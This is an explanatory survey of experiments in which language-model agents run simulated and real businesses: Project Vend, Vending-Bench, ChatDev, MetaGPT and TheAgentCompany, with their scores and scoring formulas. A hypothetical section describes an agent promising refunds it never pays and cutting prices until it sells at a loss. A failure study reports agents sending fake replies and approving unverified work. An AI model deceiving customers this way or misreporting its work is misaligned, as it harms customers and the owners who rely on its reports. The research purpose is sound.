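# Experiments with language-model agents running simulated and real small businesses

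## What it means for a language model to run a business

Since 2023, researchers, companies and journalists have put language models in charge of small businesses. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. Some of the businesses are simulated, such as a software company or a vending machine. Others are real, including some that sell drinks to office workers, and a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that have human staff. People usually give the model a broad aim, such as making a profit, and observe what it does.

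There is a commercial reason for these experiments. *Project Vend*, an account of a shop that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set up in its own office, argues that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. A small shop is a convenient test because each job in it is easy. Almost anyone can reorder crisps once, but it is harder to do it every week at a sensible price while remembering last week's order. Researchers call this long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep pursuing an aim sensibly over thousands of steps.

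Safety is another reason to run these experiments. Backlund and Petersson (2025) point out in *Vending-Bench* that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire money and manage resources, so knowing how well models do both is useful. They founded Andon Labs, the start-up behind most of the agent-run shops so far.

### From model to agent

A language model can write "order a crate of cola", but other software has to place the order. A tool is any action that this software can carry out, such as sending an email, searching the web or changing a price. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions through tools and reading the results.

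In a shop, the loop works roughly as follows. The software sends the model a block of text containing its instructions, the recent history and the morning's sales. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that reports stock levels. The software runs the tool, adds the result (nine cans left) to the text and sends everything back. The model then requests an email to a wholesaler, the software sends it and adds a confirmation, and the loop repeats, perhaps thousands of times. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as these tool results, because otherwise it builds on its own guess about what happened. Designers also need a way to end the loop. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, a run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay its daily fee for ten days in a row.

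Anthropic's guide distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps and the model carries out each one. Some of the "AI companies" in the literature are closer to workflows than their names suggest.

The agent gets its role and objective from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. In the short excerpt published from the office shop's prompt, the model is the owner of a vending machine. Its task is to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Most of the remaining lines give addresses, the size of the machine and the hourly price of human labour. The excerpt has no target margin or discount policy.

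Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns against prompts with rules so detailed that they break in situations the writer did not foresee, and against guidance so vague that it assumes knowledge the model lacks. "Make a profit" leans towards the vague end, partly on purpose, because the experimenters want to see how the agent decides the details.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and rules for calling it again. When Claude runs a shop, the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and a poor search tool or a missing customer record can look a lot like poor judgement. A scaffold can also become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a fix that engineers added because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of the text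 it could handle. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the fix was no longer needed. A result from one pairing of model and scaffold may therefore not carry over to the next.

### Why an agent needs notes

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Weeks of running a shop produce far more emails, price changes and sales reports than fit in the window, and the model has no other memory of the work. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, says each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". The agent knows only what was written down for it in earlier sessions about the work done so far.

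Larger context windows help up to a point. In the transformer, the design these models use, every token can attend to every other token, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs the model has to handle. Anthropic's engineers report that recall gets worse as the window fills, a decline known as context rot. The decline is gradual and milder in some models than in others, but they say it appears in all of them.

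Designers give agents somewhere to keep notes because a model may not have access to its full history. In most of Backlund and Petersson's experiments, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, perhaps 20,000 words of English. It also had a scratchpad for free text, a store for labelled facts such as a supplier's account number, and a database it could search for passages close in meaning to a query. The office shop's agent had note-taking tools for the same reason, which it could use to track its balance and projected cash flow.

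Another method is compaction, in which the model summarises its history as the context window fills and then continues from the summary. A lead agent can also pass a job to a sub-agent, a second model with a clean window, which reads as much as it needs and returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Summarizing discards details before it is clear which ones will matter. An order placed on Tuesday may look trivial when the agent writes its summary but matter a good deal on Friday, when the agent is deciding whether to order again. Keeping a complete log outside the context window partly solves this, but the agent still has to look in it. Notes, too, are useful only if the agent opens them, and a mistaken note may be worse than none because the model later reads it as fact.

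### Objectives and sub-goals

An objective is the broad aim people give an agent. A sub-goal is a narrower aim the agent adopts to reach that objective, without being told to.

Suppose an owner tells a shop agent to make a profit. After a few slow days, the agent decides to win repeat customers. It starts recording who bought what, stocks a regular's favourite biscuits and offers ten per cent off to anyone who comes back. Profit is the objective and repeat custom is the sub-goal. The biscuits and the discount are steps towards repeat custom, although they could also be called very small sub-goals, and the choice of label makes little difference.

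Delegating a goal like profit requires sub-goals, because the goal doesn't specify any action. Someone has to turn "make money" into "buy forty cans by Thursday", and if the owner does all of that, the owner is running the shop. Anthropic's guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps or program a fixed path. Most of the work of running a café is in the operational details. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the Stockholm café's agent was instructed to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out those details by itself.

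Delegation can also go wrong here. The ten per cent discount brings people back, so the imaginary agent tries twenty, then forty, until it is selling biscuits for less than it paid for them. The number of returning customers keeps rising, but the sub-goal no longer serves the objective that justified it. The agent may well not notice, particularly if the note it reads each morning includes "build loyalty" but not the reason for it.

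Or the sub-goal might serve profit perfectly well and still be something the owner would have forbidden. The agent could keep customers sweet by promising refunds that it never pays. The owner did not write "be honest" in the instructions because a human manager would have taken that as read. Mistakes of either kind also tend to build on each other. Anthropic's guide lists compounding errors among the costs of autonomy, and a bad sub-goal adopted in the first week can shape every order after it. (Human firms know this problem too: a manager whose bonus depends on sales volume may sell a great deal at a loss.)

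When experimenters fix the narrower aims in advance, those aims are tasks, and the experiment shows little about what an agent would choose for itself. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) deliberately fixed the aims in *The Agent Company*. They wrote each assignment and divided it into checkpoints worth a set number of points, which makes scoring much cleaner.

### The experiments

| Experiment | Year | Who ran it | Simulated or real | One agent or several | Who chose the narrower aims | Measure |
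|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 2023 | Researchers led from Tsinghua University | Simulated software company | Several | The designers, through fixed roles and phases | Quality of the finished program |
| MetaGPT | 2023 | DeepWisdom and university researchers | Simulated software company | Several | The designers, through fixed roles and procedures | Whether the code ran and passed tests |
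| TheAgentCompany | 2024 | Researchers led from Carnegie Mellon University | Simulated office | One, with simulated colleagues | The researchers | Tasks completed, with partial credit |
| Vending-Bench | 2025 | Andon Labs | Simulated vending machine | One, with a helper for physical tasks | The agent | Net worth at the end of the run |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 2025 | Andon Labs | Simulated vending machine | One | The agent | Money balance after a simulated year |
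| Project Vend, phase one | 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Real office shop | One | The agent | Net worth over about a month, and staff observation |
| Project Vend, phase two | 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Real office shops | Several | The agents | Profit or loss, and staff observation |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom machine | 2025 | Andon Labs and Anthropic, with the newspaper | Real vending machine | One at first, later two | The agents | Profit or loss, and reporters' observation |
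| AI Village | 2025 onwards | Sage, a non-profit | Real websites and online tools | Several | The agents, within a goal set by the organisers | Progress on each goal |
| HurumoAI | 2025 | Evan Ratliff, a journalist | Real start-up with agents as staff | Several | The founder and the agents | No formal score; a journalist's account |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | 2026 | Andon Labs | Real store with human staff | A lead agent with sub-agents | The lead agent | Sales and spending, and logs of the agent's conduct |
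| Andon Café, Stockholm | 2026 | Andon Labs | Real café with human staff | A lead agent with sub-agents | The lead agent | Sales against budget, and observation |

The office shop was only partly real. It had real customers and stock, but Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send mail to the outside world. The simulated vending machine business also uses some real information. When the agent writes to a wholesaler that exists, another language model writes the reply using information about that company from the web.

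Andon Labs was involved in seven of the twelve experiments. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the firm has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models such tests showcase. The organisation describing an experiment is often the one that built it, and a company that tests agents benefits when agents are both impressive and in need of testing. Andon Labs's reports may still be accurate, and both it and Anthropic have published unflattering material.

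### Three questions to ask of every study

Experiments differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco store's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Blooloop quotes Andon Labs as leaving the agent to "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, aimed for task descriptions clear enough that a human worker could finish without asking for further instructions. Both designs are reasonable, but success in one is weak evidence about the other, and Xu and colleagues caution against using their benchmark alone to judge whether a whole job can be automated. Small hints also affect how much the agent decides for itself. Anthropic told its shopkeeper that it need not stick to ordinary office snacks, so an adventurous product range would not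 have been wholly the agent's own idea.

Human support is the work people do for an agent-run business. Corrective support, such as cancelling a bad order or sorting out a permit, is much easier to overlook than physical support, such as filling the fridge. SFist, relaying *Business Insider*, quotes Petersson saying that Andon Labs' founders helped with the lease, permits and other legal matters, although Fortune (2026) describes the company's store and café as having no human decision-makers. Andon Labs also formally employs the store's staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when needed. These are good protections, but they also mean that the worst effects of a bad decision may never occur.

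Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic uncertainties to a human "Board". The agent's description of itself is weak evidence of its independence, but even this account gives people a say in strategy. The post was answering a reader who had rightly asked for logs separating the human decisions from the agent's.

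A loss is hard to interpret without a comparison, because many new cafés with experienced owners lose money at first. Anthropic judged its shop against what it would expect of a human manager, which is a sensible standard, but it had no human-run shop to check that expectation against. An experiment with a real shop is also usually run only once, so it is hard to separate luck from skill.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and Xu and colleagues ran twelve models with the same scaffold, so differences in score there come more from the models than from the software around them. There is less evidence for comparing models with people. The human baseline in *Vending-Bench* is one person who worked at the simulation for five hours through a chat interface, with no prior knowledge of the task. That person and the models had fairly similar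 information, but a single newcomer's result doesn't show how much people vary or how an experienced shopkeeper would have done.

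## Software companies made of role-playing agents: ChatDev and MetaGPT

In 2023 two groups of researchers built ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulated software companies made of language-model agents. A person typed a short request, for example for a game or a drawing program, and agents with job titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester passed the work along until they had a finished program. Both systems are role-based frameworks, which give several agents fixed company roles and a fixed order of work.

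ChatDev and MetaGPT are now mostly of historical interest. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and researchers have since changed both the models and the design. Some later systems generate the team and its workflow automatically, while others let a lead agent decide when to hand work to subagents. In 2026, researchers were still testing whether a model works better as a team of specialists than alone.

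### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows the waterfall model, a traditional approach to software projects in which each phase finishes before the next begins. Its three phases, design, coding and testing, are divided into five conversations that form a "chat chain". Each conversation is between two agents. The instructor says what to do next, the assistant replies with a proposal, and they go back and forth until they agree.

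Suppose the request is for Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The design conversation settles matters such as who the program is for and what its interface looks like. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later extension of ChatDev, the agents in this phase play the chief executive and the chief technology officer. A programmer then writes a first version of the code. This version often has gaps, such as a named function with no code inside it, so the third conversation fills them. A reviewer reads the code and suggests corrections without running it. Finally, a tester runs the program and reports any errors to the programmer, who tries again. A conversation ends when two rounds leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

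Two chatbots talking to each other do not reliably stay in role. Qian and colleagues describe agents that swapped roles, repeated instructions or sent fake replies. To prevent this, the researchers gave each pair of agents closely matching system prompts that described the subtask, the two roles, the available tools and the conditions for finishing. Within a phase, the agents see the conversation so far, but the next phase receives only the agreed solutions. This saves space in the context window but loses the reasons behind a decision.

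ChatDev also has a method for reducing hallucination, in which a model produces false or invented output. In code, this can mean referring to a library (a package of ready-made code) that the program never loads. Qian and colleagues noticed that such errors often followed vague instructions, so they prompted the assistant to reverse roles, ask the instructor for missing details such as the library's exact name, and get a specific reply before changing the code. The assistant handles one problem at a time, so a program with several problems needs several rounds. The researchers call this communicative dehallucination and used it for code completion, review and testing.

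### MetaGPT: documents in place of conversation

In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), agents pass work to each other through documents and diagrams with a set format. The paper argues against using free conversation for this, comparing it to the game of Chinese whispers, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it.

The formats come from standard operating procedures, the written routines by which organisations say who does what, in which order and to what standard. MetaGPT's procedures have five roles: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality assurance engineer, who tests the code. Each role has a profile, a goal, constraints and its own skills. The product manager can search the web, for example, and the engineer can run code. (Anthropic later imposed procedures on its office shop's agent too.)

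Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool, so the engineer can look up the product manager's requirements without asking for a copy. Reading everything in the pool would soon overload an agent, so Hong and colleagues had each role subscribe to the kinds of message it needs. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived.

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and the reviewers missed errors because they hallucinated too. The researchers then had the engineer agent run the program and write tests for its parts. If something fails, the engineer checks the error against the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then revises the code, with at most three retries. Anthropic's guide recommends this kind of "ground truth" from the environment, which is easy to get here because a program can be run.

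### A colour meter, role by role

Hong and colleagues give a worked example in an appendix, although it seems to mix two programs. The user asks for a drawing app, but the requirements document describes a colour meter, a tool that shows the red, green and blue values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. The hand-offs are still easy to follow.

The product manager writes the requirements document, which attributes the request to "the boss", lists goals such as accurate readings that update in real time, and describes what users would want from the tool. It also compares five existing colour pickers, including one described as "simple and easy to use" but lacking live updates. The accompanying chart of competitors is headed "Reach and engagement of campaigns", which has nothing to do with either program.

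The architect turns this into a technical design. It chooses one Python library for the window and another for reading pixels from the screen, and lists four files: a main program, a colour picker, an interface and a set of tests. The design document has a field for unclear points, where the architect writes that the requirement is clear. Diagrams show how the parts of the program call one another. The project manager then makes each file a separate task and assigns the tasks to engineers.

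The appendix shows one of the engineer's files, which creates a button that opens a box for choosing a colour. Nothing in the file reads the screen, so it probably belongs to the drawing app. The quality assurance engineer's tests check that the starting colour is black and that a colour set to white reads back as white. As printed, the test file would fail because the line that loads the code under test is disabled. Hong and colleagues say the process ended with a working drawing app, and they may have assembled the appendix from two projects.

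The designers made most of the organisational decisions in advance, including the jobs, the order of work, the form of each document and the number of retries. The agents supplied the content. This makes MetaGPT a workflow as Anthropic's guide defines the term, with some freedom inside each step. ChatDev's pairs of agents have more room to discuss, but they also cannot skip a phase or hire another tester.

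Neither company does any business. MetaGPT's product manager studies competitors, but it can't turn down the request or set a price, and it has no customers to lose. Tokens cost the researchers money, but the company itself has no budget. A bad program gets a low score, which has no effect on the next project. Hong and colleagues regard this lack of carry-over between projects as a limitation, and describe an early mechanism by which agents summarise feedback from past projects and rewrite the constraints in their own prompts.

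Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev's agents sometimes went beyond the request by adding graphical interfaces or making games harder. These additions are about as close as either system came to agents setting their own sub-goals. Some may have come from the prompts, since the researchers had told one programmer agent to prefer graphical interfaces.

### What each paper measured

Qian and colleagues assembled 1,200 program requests covering education, work, life, games and creation. They scored the resulting programs on completeness, executability and consistency. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is how closely the code matches the request, measured by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how close the lists are. They multiplied the three scores to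 get overall quality.

*ChatDev: Communicative Agents for Software Development* compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one step. All three used GPT-3.5. The paper also tested ChatDev with its chain stopped early or parts of it removed.

| System or variant | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
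| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |
| ChatDev, stopped after first code | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.251 |
| ChatDev, stopped after completion | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.369 |
| ChatDev, stopped after review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.372 |
| ChatDev without asking back | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.309 |
| ChatDev without roles | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.739 | 0.221 |

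ChatDev leads mostly because more of its programs run. The systems differ little in consistency. A program can score well on all three measures and still get the rules of Gomoku wrong. Between ChatDev's completion phase and the end of testing, the number of programs that run rises, but fewer are free of placeholders.

Removing the roles hurt performance the most, which Qian and colleagues take as evidence that assigning roles is important. But they explain the drop by the loss of specific instructions. Without the instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, the programmer wrote programs that run only from a command line, and without a prompt to look carefully for bugs, the reviewer gave vague advice. A single agent could have received both instructions, so the test shows that detailed prompts help but gives less evidence about whether they need to be split among different agents.

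In paired comparisons, human judges preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 57 per cent of the time. Qian and colleagues warn against overestimating their agents, which often implement simple logic and may use fixed placeholder data where a real system would query a database. They consider the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications.

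Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two public sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent of the HumanEval problems and 87.7 per cent of the MBPP problems at the first attempt. They compare the HumanEval result with OpenAI's figure of 67 per cent for GPT-4 alone, which would put MetaGPT about 19 points ahead.

The gap looks much smaller in the appendix. GPT-4 alone averaged 72.4 per cent over five runs, and 81.2 per cent once Hong and colleagues extracted the code from its replies more carefully. They also report that running the code and correcting errors added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score on the same test. Without those points, MetaGPT would score about 81.7 per cent, half a point more than GPT-4 alone. HumanEval problems are short and hardly need an architect role, so this doesn't settle whether roles help with larger programs.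 But most of the gain on this test seems to come from running the code, which one agent can do just as well.

To test larger programs, the researchers wrote 70 tasks and used seven in the main comparison, including a snake game and a spreadsheet processor. They rated each program from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, and MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, against 2.5 for ChatDev's. Three more general agent systems, AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse, got the lowest rating on every task. Without feedback from running the code, MetaGPT's average rating was only slightly lower, at 3.67, but its programs needed 2.25 manual corrections instead of 0.83.

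Hong and colleagues then removed roles, using only two tasks.

| Roles present | Rating (1 to 4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The pattern favours a full team, but the average covers two tasks, so rating one program a point higher raises it by half a point. The engineer working alone also had no planning documents, because the agents who wrote them had been removed. A fairer comparison would have used one agent told to write the requirements and the design before the code.

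Qian and colleagues found ChatDev clearly better than MetaGPT, and Hong and colleagues found the opposite. Qian and colleagues could run only about 41 per cent of MetaGPT's programs, while Hong and colleagues rated them close to flawless. The choice of language model accounts for some of this difference. On five of Hong and colleagues' tasks, MetaGPT's rating was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The two papers also used different tasks and measures, so neither ranking is worth much without an outside test.

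### Why the teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams of agents often performed little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They ran seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and kept a trace, or full record, of what the agents wrote and did in each run.

Human experts read 150 traces and listed the failures they found. They refined the definitions until people labelling the same traces separately mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then applied the labels more widely. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, so most of the labels are a model's judgement, which the researchers checked against human labels.

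The list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The largest group concerns system design. Agents disobey the task or their role, lose the conversation history, fail to notice that they should stop, or repeat steps they have already finished, which was the most common failure of all. In the second group, agents work badly together. They ignore one another's input, withhold information, drift off the task, or go ahead without asking about something unclear, which ChatDev's asking-back device was meant to prevent. The smallest group concerns checking. Agents finish too early or approve work they have not properly verified.

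ChatDev produced a chess program that did not enforce the rules of chess. ChatDev had agents to review and test the code, but they checked little more than whether it compiled. A program like this would have counted as a success under Qian and colleagues' executability score.

Cemri and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it did what the request asked. ChatDev initially scored 25.0 per cent on their set of small programs. They plot MetaGPT's result on a chart without giving a figure; fractions in one of their tables would fit 12 correct programs out of 30, or 40 per cent, but this is an inference. The results suggest that many programs run without doing what was asked, although neither figure is directly comparable with ChatDev's 88 per cent for executability, because the tasks and models were different.

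Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev in two ways. They rewrote the role descriptions so that a junior agent could no longer end a discussion before its superior was satisfied, and correctness rose to 34.4 per cent. They also changed the workflow from a one-way chain to a loop that ends when the chief technology officer confirms that the reviewers' points have been addressed, or when it reaches a limit on rounds. Correctness with that version was 40.6 per cent. These percentages match 11 and 13 correct programs out of 32, compared with 8 for the original ChatDev, so the new workflow produced about five more correct programs, but most requests still failed.

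A better organisation chart clearly helps, but the remaining failures could come from the model, the structure or both. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run because causes often interact. It examines only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it is hard to know how often the same problems occur in teams that succeed.

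These simulated companies also avoid some problems that real ones have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind Cemri and colleagues' list of failures share a workspace and an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents. Other failures appear when agents keep private information and answer to different people. For instance, an agent may never discover that another one has the ability it needs. Repeated steps and lost conversation history, both on Cemri and colleagues' list, have no counterpart in the paper's own list because they require a shared process. A software company with one message pool is probably a poor guide to dealings between separate firms.

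### Letting software draw the organisation chart

Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev's workflow by hand, but others had already tried to automate such changes. *Think-on-Process* keeps ChatDev's roles, seven in its version, and generates a new process for each request. A simple calculator might then need fewer phases than a multiplayer game. ChatDev follows the generated process, and the testers' results help to assess whether it was good.

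In *MetaAgent* (2025), software also designs the team, once for each type of task. The design stage uses extra tokens, but the finished teams used fewer on average than MetaGPT's hand-designed company, and the paper describes their performance as higher or comparable. The token comparison covers only five machine-learning tasks and six software tasks. AutoAgents designs a new team for every case, which the researchers found more expensive and harder to apply widely.

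In these systems, a program rather than the human designer divides the labour, but the agents doing the work still do not choose their own jobs.

### A team against one agent at equal cost

Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. GPT-Engineer used about 7,200 tokens per program and finished in 16 seconds, while ChatDev used about 22,900 tokens and took 148 seconds. ChatDev did better, but the researchers didn't let GPT-Engineer use the extra tokens to make a second attempt or test its own code.

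More recent single agents usually do test their own code, and they have closed much of the gap with teams. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compared seven agent systems on completeness, executability and consistency, measures like those Qian and colleagues used. Teams produced more complete programs in all five categories of software. Single agents did better on executability and consistency and were, in the paper's assessment, more effective overall. This reverses ChatDev's result on executability, where its lead had been greatest. However, the comparison averages over quite different systems, so the teams and single agents differed in more than the number of agents.

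There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a team of identical models can do more than a single model. Within a given test in *ChatDev* or *MetaGPT*, every employee is the same model with a different prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that one model could play all the roles in turn. At each step, it takes the current role's instructions, reads the text that role would have read and writes the next message. If the settings are the same, any given transcript is as likely as it would be with separate agents.

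The single model may also need less computation. Separate agents each process the shared text again at every step, while a single model can cache its earlier processing and read only what is new. Writing the reply takes roughly the same work either way. The saving disappears when the agents have no text in common, and it shrinks in a system like ChatDev, which passes only the solutions between phases. Changing the instructions at the start of a prompt also usually makes the cached work after them unusable. The comparison does not cover teams that combine different models or work in parallel to save time.

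Tests outside programming also show little or no benefit from using more than one agent. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in business software, including ServiceNow and GitLab. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.7 per cent at $0.56 a task, while a planner paired with an executor completed 74.8 per cent at $0.80. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, one agent completed 78.7 per cent and the pair 78.8 per cent, and the pair still cost more. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) includes a simulated online shopping task, on which a team scored 0.185 and a single agent 0.245, although the team made about 50 per cent more calls to the model. The difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

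The closest current equivalent of the 2023 experiments is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), in which agents built whole code repositories (the files that make up a program). The paper compared GPT-6.1 Sol working alone with Sol as a lead agent that could delegate to subagents, which ran either Sol or a weaker model.

On NL2Repo, one of the paper's two benchmarks, the team with equally strong subagents scored 2.9 points higher than the single agent but cost 3.8 times as much. The lead is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 3.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The team with weaker subagents scored 2.4 points lower than the single agent and cost 1.7 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent outscored both teams at every budget from about $1 to $5, and the team with weaker subagents was slightly ahead only below $0.90. On the other benchmark, ProgramBench,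 neither team outscored the single agent at equal cost.

Delegating did not reduce the lead agent's work either. In the team with weaker subagents, the lead agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as the single agent that did the whole job. Some of that cost presumably came from writing instructions, reading what the subagents sent back and fitting the pieces together.

The team did work faster, reaching 80 per cent of the single agent's final score in 10 minutes, while the single agent took 15. But its lead agent calls on subagents when it chooses, and the 2026 tests did not include current models in fixed roles such as chief executive, architect and reviewer. Fixed roles might do better than the newer teams. The 2023 papers give little reason to expect this, because their clearest gains came from detailed instructions and from running the code, both of which are possible with a single agent.

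## A simulated office: TheAgentCompany

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that gives a single agent the mixed work of an office employee, such as setting up software, filling in a tax form or arranging a meeting, whereas ChatDev and MetaGPT had teams of agents write programs. Xu and colleagues released it in December 2024 and revised it in 2025. Its tasks are fixed and marked automatically, so researchers can compare different models on the same work. Newer models have since replaced the ones with published scores, so the results are best read as a record of what earlier models could do.

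### The office and its staff

The agent works for an imaginary start-up that makes databases, search software and AI tools. Its workspace stands in for a work laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a terminal for typing commands. It can reach the company's four internal websites: GitLab for code, Plane for project management, ownCloud for files and office documents, and RocketChat for messages. These are real open-source products that researchers can run on their own machines and reset, so every agent starts with the same files and records.

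The staff list names 17 simulated colleagues, each with a job title and particular projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all of them, regardless of which model is being tested. The agent is also on the list, with its role, responsibilities and projects each given as "All".

Some tasks depend on information that only a colleague has. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily and Liu. Emily is free on Wednesday and Thursday and Liu only on Thursday, so the agent proposes Thursday at 10:30 and both accept. In another, a colleague's equipment request exceeds the department's budget, and the agent persuades the colleague to ask for less.

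The simulated colleagues can also make mistakes, which could lower the agent's score. Xu et al. checked an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found one faulty run. They traced the fault to an ambiguous prompt and fixed it.

### How the tasks were written

To choose the tasks, Xu and colleagues consulted O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in different occupations. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours over two months building 175 tasks, about 17 hours each. Ten working engineers contributed to the software tasks, and two senior staff from human resources and administration helped with the office ones. But Xu and colleagues say the content came mostly from introspection by people familiar with such workplaces, so it may not match what real companies ask for.

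Each task has a description in English, a script that sets up the environment, and a list of checkpoints worth points. One finance task asks the agent to complete a section of a US tax form for research credits. The agent must find the company's figures in one file and research wages in another, read the form's instructions, and ask the finance director, David Wong, about anything ambiguous. It earns five points if all 16 answers are correct and three for asking the right person about two ambiguous questions.

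Each task's writer had to show with a screenshot that a correct solution would get full marks. Other members of the group reviewed the code, and someone who had not written any tasks compared the points across all the tasks.

### Scoring

The benchmark reports two main scores. Full completion is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 if it misses any. The second score adds partial credit:

**Partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × full completion**

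Suppose a task is worth five points and the agent earns four. Its partial score is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, because the other half of the score is awarded only for completing the whole task. The fifth point would raise the score to 1, so it adds 0.6, while each of the first four adds 0.1. This weighting makes sense for a tax form, but perhaps less for a report with one heading missing.

Xu and colleagues give a longer example, in which the agent manages a sprint, a short planning period for a software team. The agent moves unfinished work to the next sprint (two points out of two) and notifies the people responsible (one out of one). It then downloads the project's code but fails to run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover (one out of two). It loses the last three points because it never writes the report or responds to the manager's feedback. Its total of four points out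 of eight gives it a score of 0.25.

The formula can be confusing. An agent that earned seven points out of eight has a published score of 0.44, which is correct because half of seven eighths is 0.4375. Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests published under a UK government account, has adapted ten of the tasks, and its documentation wrongly suggests that this score should be 0.75 or higher.

Most of the marking programs are short scripts that inspect files, websites or the agent's record of actions. In 51 tasks, a language model can judge an answer if a simpler keyword check fails. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also plays the simulated colleagues. It was the best agent in the first version of the paper, so it marked some of its own work. Xu and colleagues think this matters little because the judgements are simple, such as whether a piece of information appears in the text.

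The ordinary scripts may be a bigger problem. Inspect Evals reports faults in many of the scorers it examined. Some reject correct answers over small differences in formatting, and others penalise agents for failing to meet requirements that the task never stated. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the benchmark, also describes scripts that err in the agent's favour by awarding points because a file exists or a keyword appears in the agent's record. It is hard to say whether the errors raise or lower the overall scores.

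### The first results and the revision

In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24.0 per cent of the tasks. In the revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 30.3 per cent. All the agents in this table used OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average steps | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27.2 | $4.20 |
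| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 27.8 | $4.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29.2 | $6.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 39.9 | $0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 14.6 | $1.30 |

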